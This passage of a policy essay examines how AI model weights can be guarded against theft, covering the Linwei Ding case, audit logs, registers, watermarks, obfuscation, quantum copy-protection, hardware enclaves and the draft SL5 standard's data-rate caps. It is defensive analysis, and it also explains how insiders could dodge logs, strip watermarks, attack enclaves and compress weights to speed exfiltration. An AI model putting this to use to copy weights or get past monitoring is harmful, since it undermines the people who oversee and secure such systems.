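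Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Investigators cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The first upload was nineteen months old and the last was nearly eight months old. Google had the records but seems to have searched them thoroughly only after it had another reason to suspect him.

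The badge records were also misleading. On three days in December, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance, which made it look as though he was at work while he was in China. Google discovered this from camera footage. A hash chain would have preserved the badge records faithfully, because the scans did take place.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he was sentenced on 1 September to one day short of twelve months in prison, followed by two years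 of supervised release. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The logs helped Google reconstruct the theft, and prosecutors could build a case even though the search came late. But a custodian needs to know about a copy before anyone uses it. Weights might be easier to protect than Ding's documents in one respect, because nobody can paste a trillion parameters into a notes application and a terabyte transfer stands out more than a few PDFs at a time. However, Ding was an ordinary engineer, and the indictment doesn't suggest he had any control over Google's monitoring. A head of security, or a chief executive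 who could give orders to one, could have hidden the copying far more easily.

### How much a clean result is worth

A clean log is still some evidence that nobody has copied the weights. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how much copying the log would miss. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that somebody has made a copy, and let m be the share of copying that the check misses. If the check never raises a false alarm, then:

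chance of a copy after a clean result = p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody has made a copy, and the log misses 30 per cent of copying. A clean log reduces that chance to 0.015 ÷ 0.965, or about 1.6 per cent. If the inspector instead starts with a 5 per cent chance of theft from a vault, and the count misses 1 per cent of thefts, a count that finds nothing missing reduces the chance to about 0.05 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration, as is the last row of the table, which assumes that the thief knows where the logging stops.

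| Check | Share of thefts missed | Chance of a theft after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Vault count | 1% | 0.05% |
| Audit log | 30% | 1.6% |
| Audit log, against an insider who knows its gaps | 90% | 4.5% |

In the last case the inspector has learned almost nothing, since the chance was already 5 per cent. Rereading the log doesn't help either, because an unrecorded read will still be missing, but a second vault count by a different person may catch the first person's mistake.

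Software that monitors logs also raises false alarms. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 engineers is copying weights, and the software flags a thief 70 per cent of the time but also flags 1 per cent of honest staff each month. Analysts would have about ten innocent people to investigate every month, and the thief might not be on the list. Making the software less sensitive would save time, but it would miss more copying. This may partly explain why activity that looks damning in hindsight can go unnoticed in a log for months.

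The starting chance also rises with the number of places that hold the weights. If twenty sites each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, and the leaks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one site leaks is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18 per cent. Over five years it is about 63 per cent. To bring the yearly figure for all twenty sites back down to 1 per cent, each site would need a chance of about 0.05 per cent, which means being twenty times as secure as before. The sites probably aren't independent, since they may run the same software and share its flaws. That would make leaks tend to come together and so lower the chance of having at least one, but it would also mean that a single flaw could open many sites at once.

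If each log misses 30 per cent of copying, there is still about a 6 per cent chance that some site has leaked during the year, even when the logs at all twenty sites show no copying. That is higher than the inspector's original suspicion in the first example.

### Registers of copies

A custodian can at least try to keep track of all the authorised copies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks companies to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is for makers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

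Under that chapter, a company keeps a secure internal register of every device and location that holds weights it has not released. It manages access so that nobody can copy the weights to devices outside its control, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory. Each company must state which attackers its security is meant to withstand, and these must include insiders. A company that departs from the listed measures must find others that meet the same objectives. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by demanding documents and imposing fines, took effect on 2 August 2026.

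A register helps with forgotten copies. A company that keeps one properly will know about the old checkpoint on a research server and can delete it. If somebody finds weights on a machine that isn't listed, the company knows at once that something is wrong. The company in the example might need only fourteen of its twenty sites if nobody can explain what the other six are for.

A register of files is much weaker evidence than the register of nuclear weapons that the American government kept in the 1950s, because an inspector who finds every listed copy in place still doesn't know whether there are unlisted ones.

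The code's register is internal, so the company that might need checking also maintains it. A government could require companies to send the register to an outside body, which would make the entries harder to alter later. The outside body would still depend on the company, or on its own inspectors, to learn of a new copy.

### Tracing a leaked copy

Marking each authorised copy can help a company work out where a leaked one came from. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a forensic watermark, a 128-bit message hidden in the weights. The message gave the time and origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server that held it.

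The method spreads the message over many randomly chosen weights and changes each by a tiny amount. The size of each change is

γ = 6σ ÷ √R

where R is the number of chosen weights and σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer, a measure of how much they vary. With a million chosen weights, each change is 0.6 per cent of σ, which disappears into the ordinary variation. The owner knows where to look and can combine the tiny changes to recover the message. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip once the weights were loaded.

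A thief might adapt a stolen model by training it further, so the team tried this on a marked layer, using 1.2 million tokens of text. Fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits came out wrong, and an error-correcting code, which includes spare bits for repairing mistakes, recovered the entire message. The team tested only one layer and assumed that others would behave similarly. They did not test whether the mark survives a deliberate attempt to remove it.

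A determined thief might well try to remove the mark. Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to retrain a stolen model can compress its weights much further than companies do for everyday use. That much compression alters the weights far more than light retraining does, so it might also damage the mark. Someone with two differently marked copies could compare them to see where they differ. An insider who copies the weights before the company marks them has no mark to remove, and staff who run the marking system may know how to erase a mark or replace it with another site's. Like logging, marking works best against people who have no part in operating it.

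In January 2024 somebody anonymously posted a link on the message board 4chan to the weights of a model from the French company Mistral, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), recounted in comments to the US Commerce Department. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an employee of one of the company's early customers had leaked a watermarked version of an older model. He did not say in that statement whether the watermark had led the company to the customer. The watermark could not affect the copies that people had already downloaded.

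Mistral could examine the leaked file because the leaker had made it public. Reading a watermark of the kind that Brown and colleagues tested requires the weights, since the message is hidden in them. Someone who copies a model for private use has no reason to publish the file, so the model's owner may never get the chance to look for a watermark.

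## Has digital information ever been made impossible to copy?

Nobody has made an ordinary computer file impossible to copy. But a person can own a bitcoin much as they own a gold coin, even though every computer on the network holds the same data, and an unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly. If model weights could share either property, a custodian would have something that only one party can have at a time, and would not need to search logs for signs of a second copy.

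### Digital cash and shared ledgers

Suppose Alice has a file that is worth ten pounds. She can send it to Bob and then send the same file to Carol, and neither can tell from the file that the other has it. This is called double spending. Banks prevent it by keeping the accounts themselves, so a payment counts only when the bank moves the money.

In 2008, *Bitcoin*, by an unidentified author using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed a way to prevent people from spending the same digital coin twice without relying on a bank. A coin is a chain of digital signatures, each of which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. To pay Bob, Alice signs the coin over to him. Bob can check all the earlier signatures, but he can't see whether Alice has already signed the same coin over to Carol. He can rule that out only if he knows about every payment, so people announce all payments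 publicly and the network agrees on their order. If Alice spends the same coin twice, only the earlier payment counts.

The computers on the network gather payments into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before, as in a tamper-evident log. Adding a block requires a proof of work, a puzzle that a computer can solve only by a great deal of guessing, and the network accepts the chain with the most work behind it. To cancel an old payment, an attacker must redo the work on that block and all the later ones while everyone else keeps adding more. If honest computers find the next block with probability p and the attacker with probability q, an attacker who is z blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability

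(q ÷ p)ᶻ if q is less than p, and 1 otherwise.

Nakamoto also allowed for the blocks an attacker might prepare while the payee waits. An attacker with 10 per cent of the computing power has less than one chance in a thousand of reversing a payment after five further blocks, or about fifty minutes at one block every ten minutes. For the same assurance against an attacker with 45 per cent, the payee would have to wait for 340 blocks, more than two days, and no wait is long enough against an attacker with half or more.

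None of this stops anyone from copying data. Even Alice's secret key is a short number that a thief can copy. Alice and the thief could then both sign payments of the same coin, but the network would accept only one. The coin is rivalrous because people accept a single history of who owns it.

Ethereum, another such network, shows how much depends on that acceptance. In June 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as software on the network, and took about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency. The following month most users switched to a version of the ledger that put the money out of the thief's reach. A minority kept the original ledger, which left the theft in place, and people who had held ether before the split now had coins on both. Most of the network could undo the theft by agreeing to, which is close to taking a weapon back into custody, but no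 such agreement could make a leaked model stop working.

### Electronic documents that only one person can hold

Lawyers faced the same problem with trade documents. Whoever holds a paper bill of lading can collect the cargo it describes, so two valid copies would create two claims to the same cargo. In July 2017, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law that governments can use to recognise electronic versions. According to UNCITRAL (2017), the rules allow registries, tokens and shared ledgers.

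When UNCITRAL drafted its Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records, it began with the idea that an electronic document should be unique, like a sheet of paper, but gave that up. According to the law's explanatory note, an absolute guarantee against copying may not be technically feasible, and paper doesn't provide one either. The law instead requires a reliable method to identify which record carries the right and to establish who controls that record. Under article 11, exclusive control of the record takes the place of possession of the paper. UNCITRAL lists 13 states with legislation based on or influenced by the model law, including Britain, France, Singapore and China, although China's covers only bills of lading.

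Under Britain's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023*, a document qualifies only if a reliable system distinguishes it from any copies, allows only one person (or several acting jointly) to control it at a time, and deprives the old holder of control when it passes to a new one. These requirements nearly define custody. But under the Act, reading or viewing a document does not by itself count as using it. An exporter can therefore email copies of an electronic bill of lading to anyone, since a copy won't release the cargo, whereas a thief only needs to read the file to steal model weights.

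Whether anyone can own a digital thing also depends partly on rivalry. English law traditionally sorted personal property into physical things and legal claims such as debts. *Digital Assets* (2023), a report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that some digital things can be property although they fit neither category. It described a crypto-token as something that exists through a network of participants actively running software. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the commission excluded information because it considered it "neither rivalrous nor independent", and excluded digital files for the same reasons.

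The Law Commission's *Digital assets as personal property* (2024) argued that property law exists largely to allocate rivalrous things, because without it people could keep them only by physically holding others off. Under the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a digital thing is not barred from being property merely because it is neither a "thing in possession" nor a "thing in action". The courts still decide which things qualify, and on the commission's reasoning a file of weights probably would not, because someone can copy it without depriving the holder of it.

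The ledger and the registry work because the holder of a token wants something from other people, who can check the record before they hand over goods or money. Someone using a stolen model doesn't need anyone else to accept the copy, since it runs on a chip as well as the original does. A government could still keep a ledger of who may run a model, and cloud companies could refuse to run it for anyone else. That would hinder a thief who has to rent computers, but not a chief executive or a state with its own data centre.

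### Copy protection in software

A program is a string of symbols, and a computer that can read the string to run it can also copy it. Software companies have tried to get around this by adding checks, such as a demand for a serial number, but the check is part of the string too, so someone with the file can find it and remove it.

Encryption prevents useful copying only while the key and the decrypted data stay secret. In the 1990s film studios encrypted DVDs and licensed the decryption keys to the makers of players. Each player had to contain a key and produce a film that people could watch. In 1999, after one of the keys was found in a software player, programmers published DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. A company that encrypts its weights has the same problem whenever it runs the model on ordinary chips.

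Obfuscation, a more ambitious approach, rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can understand how it works. With the strongest version, called a virtual black box, people could learn nothing from the program's code that they couldn't learn from its inputs and outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can do this for every program.

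In outline, their proof uses two small programs and two long random strings, α and β. Program C returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program's code as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only run the programs on chosen inputs will almost certainly never guess α, so to them C looks like a program that always returns 0. Someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can run D on C and get 1, which shows that C does not always return 0. The code therefore reveals a fact that running the programs on chosen inputs could not. Barak and colleagues then combined the pair into a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

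The proof uses a contrived program and leaves open whether somebody could obfuscate a particular language model. But even a perfectly obfuscated model would still be a string of bits, which a thief could copy whole and run without understanding it.

Obfuscation could still help if the company first built a lock into the model, so that it answered a question only if a custodian had signed that question with a secret key. A thief could delete this check from ordinary code, but in obfuscated code the thief couldn't find it or separate it from the rest. Any number of people could then hold the file, but none could use it without the custodian's signature. This would be use control, like the coded switches on nuclear weapons. The custodian would still have to guard the signing key, which is also a copyable file, but a much smaller one that never has to leave the custodian's machines.

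A weaker kind of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, may be achievable for all programs. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which of them produced a given scrambled version. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build it from fairly well-studied mathematical assumptions. It isn't clear that this guarantee would be enough to hide a lock inside a language model. Obfuscated code also takes so much computation to run that implementations have been limited to toy programs, which are far smaller than a model with a trillion parameters.

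Obfuscating the version that goes out to data centres also does nothing about a plaintext copy that an engineer made the week before.

### Information that nature does not let anyone copy

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can also be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. Suppose a machine can copy both basic states perfectly onto a blank qubit:

|0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩

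|1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to a superposition is the sum of what it does to each part:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 |blank⟩ → (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

Two real copies of the superposition would instead be

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2

These are different states, so a machine that copies 0 and 1 correctly must fail on the superposition. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published this result, the no-cloning theorem, in 1982, and Dennis Dieks published it independently the same year. The theorem does not forbid copying the plain states 0 and 1, which are all an ordinary file contains. Storing the weights on a quantum device as zeros and ones would therefore not make them impossible to copy.

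Around 1970, Stephen Wiesner thought of using quantum states as money. In his scheme, each banknote carries a row of qubits, each in one of four possible states, and only the bank knows which. A forger has at most a three in four chance of turning one qubit into two that both pass inspection, so for a note with 100 qubits the chance is at most (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion. Only the bank can check such a note, so it is a little like a bill of lading with one registry.

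Wiesner's idea raises the question of whether a program, like his banknote, could be made impossible to copy. Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, first presented in 2009, asked whether a quantum state could let its holder compute a function as often as they liked without letting them make a second state that did the same. Repeated use is possible because reading an answer that was already almost certain hardly disturbs the state. With such a state, a custodian could hand over a program without keeping a copy, which the laws on electronic documents could only imitate.

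Aaronson proved that quantum copy-protection is possible for any family of functions that nobody can efficiently learn from questions and answers, but only relative to a quantum oracle. An oracle is an imaginary black box that everyone can use and nobody can open, so the proof shows that copy-protection is a coherent goal but not how to achieve it. Without an oracle, he had candidate schemes only for point functions, which give a special response to one secret input, as a password check does. *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (2012) raised the question of whether an ordinary, non-quantum oracle would be enough. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) showed that it would. This brought the idea closer to practice, because a well-obfuscated program might replace the oracle.

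Quantum copy protection can only work for functions that nobody can learn from the program's answers. If the holder of a protected program can learn its function that way, they can write an ordinary program for it and copy that. Distillation shows that language models are at least partly learnable in this way. How much of a frontier model's ability can be learned from its answers is an open question, but no quantum state can protect that part.

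In 2020, Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some functions can be copied by anyone who holds a working program for them, quantum or classical, even though nobody can learn those functions by querying them. As in the proof by Barak and colleagues, the copier runs the program on a disguised description of itself.

The same construction rules out a general method of secure software leasing, in which a customer returns a quantum program and the vendor checks that it has come back intact. This holds even though leasing gives a weaker guarantee than copy-protection, covering only leftover copies that run on the vendor's official software. Researchers built these counterexamples to break the schemes, and nobody has shown that a language model behaves like them.

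More recent work protects wider classes of function. *A Modular Approach to Unclonable Cryptography* (2024), by Ananth and Amit Behera, gives a recipe for protecting puncturable functions. A function is puncturable if one can release a version that works on every input except one and gives no hint of the missing answer. Many cryptographic functions have this property, but a language model probably doesn't, since its answers to similar questions would reveal most of the missing one. The recipe also assumes indistinguishability obfuscation that a quantum computer can't break, and the 2021 construction rests partly on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

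In *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2024), Sam Gunn and Ramis Movassagh proposed a quantum token that lets its holder run a program once, and they explicitly had generative AI in mind. The holder uses up the token to produce a kind of signature on a question, and the program answers only if the signature is valid. The token can stay the same size however large the model is, and the model runs on ordinary chips. Of the quantum proposals here, this one comes closest to applying to model weights, but its security proof treats the model as a black box. Someone who can read the weights can run the model without a token, so the proposal still depends on obfuscation or sealed hardware.

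### Proving that a copy is gone

Another weakness of custody over files is that nobody can prove they have deleted one. In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described a scheme for certified deletion, which addresses this. The sender encodes an encrypted message in a row of qubits, some set to 0 or 1 and the others in superpositions, and keeps secret which are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the way that suits the superpositions, which destroys the information in the qubits set to 0 or 1. The results serve as a certificate, which the sender checks by comparing those from the superposed qubits with their own record. A recipient who had secretly read the message instead would have spoiled the superpositions and failed the check.

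Once the recipient has produced a valid deletion certificate, they can't recover the message even if the key later leaks. The deletion has to come before the recipient gets the key, because anyone who has decrypted the message can write it down. This would suit a custodian who keeps an encrypted model in reserve and never runs it, but it would not help an AI company prove that it had deleted a model it had been using. *Software with Certified Deletion* (2024), by James Bartusek and colleagues, goes further by letting a user run a program and then prove its deletion, but the version that works without contact with the vendor again assumes obfuscation.

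A model's size is a smaller obstacle than storage time, because an ordinary cipher can encrypt the whole terabyte and the qubits need only carry its short key. In 2025 physicists at the California Institute of Technology held about 6,100 atoms as qubits and preserved their superpositions for about 13 seconds, but a custodian might need to keep a model for years. Copy-protection is harder still, because in most schemes the obfuscated program has to run on a quantum computer. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters performs about a trillion multiplications for each token, and the best quantum processors of 2025 made an error roughly once in every thousand to ten thousand operations on pairs of qubits.

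| Route | What it protects | What it depends on | Does it fit weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ledger | A claim that other people honour, such as a coin | An honest majority of computing power, and people who check the ledger | No, because a stolen model runs without anyone's recognition |
| Registry of electronic documents | The right to collect goods or payment | A reliable system and courts that enforce it | No, because reading the file is enough to use it |
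| Obfuscation | The inner workings of a program, possibly including a lock | Unsettled cryptography at enormous cost | In theory it could lock a copy, but the file still copies |
| Quantum copy-protection | Some programs that nobody can learn from their answers | Large quantum computers, and usually obfuscation | Not now, and distillation would remain |
| One-time quantum tokens | The number of times a program runs | A black box around the model | Only if something else hides the weights |
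| Certified deletion | Encrypted data whose holder does not yet have the key | Quantum memory that lasts as long as custody does | Only for an encrypted copy that nobody has opened |

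## Can secure hardware let weights be used but not taken?

Banks already keep cryptographic keys inside sealed devices that calculate with the keys on request but never release them, so bank staff cannot read them. If a machine could hold model weights in the same way, an engineer or a minister could question the model without being able to take the weights.

### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module is a small computer, usually in a tamper-resistant case, that stores and uses cryptographic keys. When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, the bank's server passes the encrypted PIN to a module, which checks it with a secret key and returns only a yes or a no. A module normally has no command that returns the key in readable form, and many modules erase their keys if somebody opens the case. The chip in a payment card works on the same principle, so a waiter can handle a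 card without obtaining its key.

A key in a module nearly meets the conditions for custody. The bank can count its modules, lock them in a vault and take one out of service. It can also back up the key to a second module, but only through a procedure that the first module controls.

Anyone who can send requests to a hardware security module can still misuse the key inside it without extracting it. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, kept its signing keys in such modules, but in 2011 intruders took control of servers that could request signatures and used them to get false certificates signed. The intruders could sign nothing more once they lost that access, whereas someone who steals model weights can keep using the copy.

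Model weights are much harder to seal than a key. A one-terabyte model is about 31 billion times as large as a typical 32-byte key. A module uses its key for a few fixed calculations, which cryptographers chose partly because the results reveal nothing useful about the key. A language model uses a large part of its weights for every token, and its answers can be used to copy some of its ability. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Each can draw 700 watts, which makes it hard to encase them all in resin, and engineers have to replace the ones that fail. Engineers also update the software that runs models far more often than banks update the software in their modules.

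Some specialists want to build such a box anyway. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders from industry, government and research which work would do most to protect AI systems. A tamper-proof module made specially for weights came eighth in importance, but it still has to be designed and built. Confidential computing, which cloud companies already sell, came fourth.

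### Sealing the weights, step by step

Confidential computing relies on a hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular), describes how an AI company could use enclaves to run a model on someone else's machines.

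The company first encrypts the weights and sends the cloud firm only the encrypted file. The firm's staff can copy that file, but they cannot recover the weights from it without the key. Encryption protects that file only while the key stays secret, and it does not protect the original, which the company still has.

Next, the server measures its own software as it starts. Before each program runs, the hardware computes its hash, beginning with the code that starts the machine and ending with the program that will run the model. The measurement shows exactly which software is running, but not whether it is safe, because a program that copies the weights to another disk also has a hash.

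The AI company needs to receive this measurement in a form that the cloud firm cannot forge. Remote attestation does this with a digital signature:

σ = Sign(H(code), nonce)

The nonce is a random number that the company has just chosen, so the server cannot send back an old answer. The chip signs with a secret key that never leaves it, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip has loaded the expected software and is answering now. Everyone who relies on the signature has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He (2026) list this among their assumptions in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. If someone inside the manufacturer could sign false attestations, neither the AI company nor a government inspector would be able to tell.

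A key service then checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. If the signature is valid and the measurement is on the list, the service sends the enclave the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only that enclave can open. This protection is only as good as the list, because a person who controls both the service and the list could approve a program that writes the weights out.

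The enclave can now decrypt the weights and run the model. Meanwhile, the hardware blocks other software, including the core of the operating system, from reading the enclave's memory, and switches off the tools engineers normally use to watch a running program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to arrange this. The AI chip can hold the key itself, so that the server's main processor only passes along data it can't read. Or an enclave on the main processor can decrypt the weights and encrypt them again for the AI chip, so plaintext weights exist in two places. In both designs, an administrator with full control of the server's software should not be able to read the weights.

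Finally, the chips that share the model must encrypt what they send one another, so that anyone who taps a cable between them sees only scrambled data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their design. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) report in *CloakLM* that NVIDIA's recent systems do encrypt them, but that one machine without an enclave breaks the protection for the whole group. Companies also have little guidance on securing these links. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the networks linking AI chips have no points where a security team could inspect traffic or enforce a rule.

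If all of these steps succeed, the AI company knows that it sent an encrypted file to a genuine chip running approved software, and that only this software received the key. None of the steps proves that no other copy of the weights exists. An engineer could have copied the weights before anyone encrypted them, and every check would still pass. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of insecure backups, which could defeat the protection entirely.

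A custodian can, however, withdraw sealed copies remotely, which is not possible with plaintext weights. The enclave loses the key when the machine shuts down and must request it again when it restarts. The key service can deny the request, or it can require a new one every day. With daily requests, a custodian could withdraw the model within a day.

An enclave also protects only what stays in its memory, and a model's answers have to leave it to be useful. Duddu and He built a system that runs models in enclaves on several people's confidential documents, and found that an enclave alone was not enough because the model could repeat confidential details in its answers. They added training against such leaks and a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. An enclave doesn't stop distillation either, since distillation needs only the model's answers.

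### Who uses it, and at what cost

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services with enclaves, and NVIDIA's H100 was its first AI chip to offer the technology. In April 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run Gemini, its main AI model, in their own data centres, on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips with confidential computing. This is a hard test of the idea because the customer owns the building, the machine and the power supply, so Google has to rely on the enclave to keep the customer from getting the weights.

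Apple uses enclaves mainly to protect its customers. In 2024 it introduced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for a phone. Apple records the hash of each software release in a public log, and an iPhone sends its data only to a server that can attest to running software from that log. The service does not try to keep weights from Apple, but it is a useful precedent for a custodian because outsiders can see which programs Apple has approved.

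The paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs describes a design rather than a system in use, and it covers only inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. But the companies add that the owner of a dangerous model may want to seal its weights from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot read them directly. This is the paper's most important point for custody-based checks, which have to begin before anyone has read the weights.

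Jain and colleagues cite measurements in which enclaves added about 10 to 20 per cent to response times, and conclude that most inference runs without them for this reason. The delay affects every answer and gives a rival without enclaves a faster service, though it seems modest for protecting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

Cryptography offers a stricter alternative, in which the computer works on encrypted numbers and never decrypts them, so nobody would have to trust a chip maker. Duddu and He put the time needed to run generative models with such methods in the hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about 28 hours.

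### When the adversary owns the machine

A bank wants to keep its own hardware security modules secure, but the owner of a rented or on-premises machine may want to break into its enclave. Commercial enclaves stop the owner, a curious administrator or a hacker who has taken over the server from reading the weights through software. However, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that commercial threat models, the lists of attacks that a manufacturer undertakes to resist, exclude physical attacks. Jain and colleagues add that current AI chips control who may read the weights in their memory but do not encrypt them there, so someone with physical access may still be able to recover them.

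Commercial enclaves therefore offer the least protection against whoever holds the machine. That is tolerable when the holder is a cloud company, which would lose its customers if it broke into their enclaves. It would be much less tolerable if a government held the machines and the enclaves were meant to restrain that government.

The security of some AI chips also depends on the server they sit in. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the Blackwell chip relies on an enclave in the server's main processor to isolate its memory and check its code. An attacker who defeats that enclave has therefore gone a long way towards defeating the AI chip's own enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that isolate their own memory, whatever the rest of the server does. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not require users to trust the main processor, but it is not a commercial product.

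Even if an enclave runs only operations that the company has signed, and each is harmless on its own, an attacker who controls the server may also be able to run them in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues report that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest that the chip could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or that engineers could combine many small operations into a few large ones and check those thoroughly. Either approach would make the software harder to change, and they leave open whether it would work for training and research.

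### Weight Enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

If a chip cannot protect the weights from people with physical access to it, a company can try to control who has that access. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026 as version 0.1, combines hardware protection with control of physical access. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that Thiergart co-leads, whose technical group now has about 100 people, including security engineers from the leading laboratories. The Task Force wants a company to be able to resist a state-backed operation by about 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of anything public, lasting several years and costing up to $1 billion.

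The draft centres on the Weight Enclave. Despite the name, this is a facility, an isolated network in one building that holds the weights and the computers that need them. Its many chips should each have their own hardware enclave. A larger protected network, cut off from the internet, surrounds the facility, and most of the company's research would happen there.

Only approved and signed software may run in a Weight Enclave. Nobody may program interactively there, which is how most AI researchers work. Someone who wants to study the weights has to write the program elsewhere and have it tested and signed before sending it in. When AI models write and run their own experiments, the experiments run outside the enclave on machines with limited privileges, while the models' weights stay inside.

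The building resembles a government facility for handling secret intelligence. Visitors pass through two interlocking doors, wireless devices are forbidden, and metal shielding keeps electronic signals from escaping. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The racks that process the weights need their own shielding, strong enough to cut a signal's power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

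A serious objection to commercial enclaves is that companies have tended to train and study models in plaintext on ordinary machines, because training changes the weights constantly and researchers often need to look inside a model to understand it. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues answers this by putting training, adjustment and the study of a model's inner workings in the Weight Enclave along with inference. If a company worked this way from the first day of a training run, the engineers who built the model would never have had a plaintext copy to keep. This would make research hard, since an idea that now takes an afternoon to try might wait days for a signature.

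It would also restrict where a company can train. Each Weight Enclave has to fit in one building, and no network cable may link two of them directly. A company that trains one model across several sites would have to send large updates by encrypted disk. In one speculative version, sites synchronise once a day by courier, but according to the draft, training across several sites may prove infeasible under this rule.

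The chips would need features that current products lack or offer only in part. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to have an identity built in by its maker, isolate its own memory, encrypt its links to other chips, check all code before running it, and resist tampering wherever data is in plaintext. They also want it to be able to attest to all this. A chip maker has to settle such features before it finalises the design, years before a customer receives the chip. This lead time is the main reason the task force published an unfinished draft. It wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

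### Limiting how fast data can leave

The most distinctive rule in the draft concerns the connection between a Weight Enclave and everything outside it. Hardware on that connection caps the amount of data that can leave. The cap doesn't depend on anybody spotting a thief, which sets it apart from an audit log. An attacker who had taken over every program in the Weight Enclave without being noticed could still send data out only at the permitted speed:

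days to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ amount allowed out per day

Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit on outgoing data to be set according to the size of the model. At 1 gigabyte a day, for example, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years.

| Case, with 1 GB a day allowed out | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 TB model, thief uses the whole allowance | 2.7 years |
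| Kimi K3 at half a byte per parameter (1.4 TB) | 3.8 years |
| 1 TB model, thief uses a tenth of the allowance | 27 years |
| 1 TB model, compressed to a tenth of its size | 100 days |
| 1 TB model held in ten Weight Enclaves, each leaking a different tenth | 100 days |

The first row is a worst case for the defender, because if a thief took the whole allowance, the staff would have none left and would notice. A more careful thief would need far longer. But a thief can shrink the file first, as Brown and colleagues found in their work on stolen weights. They would have to do this inside the Weight Enclave, where only signed programs run, so they would also need to subvert one of those programs. The last row shows the drawback of spreading a model over many sites, since each Weight Enclave has its own allowance.

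The cap works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it doesn't hold. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so a cap of 1 gigabyte a day allows about 250 million tokens. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second without pause produces 4.3 million a day, so the cap would support about 58 such agents. The company could run more by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the Weight Enclave and sending out only results. If nine tenths of the tokens were reasoning, about 580 agents could run under the same cap.

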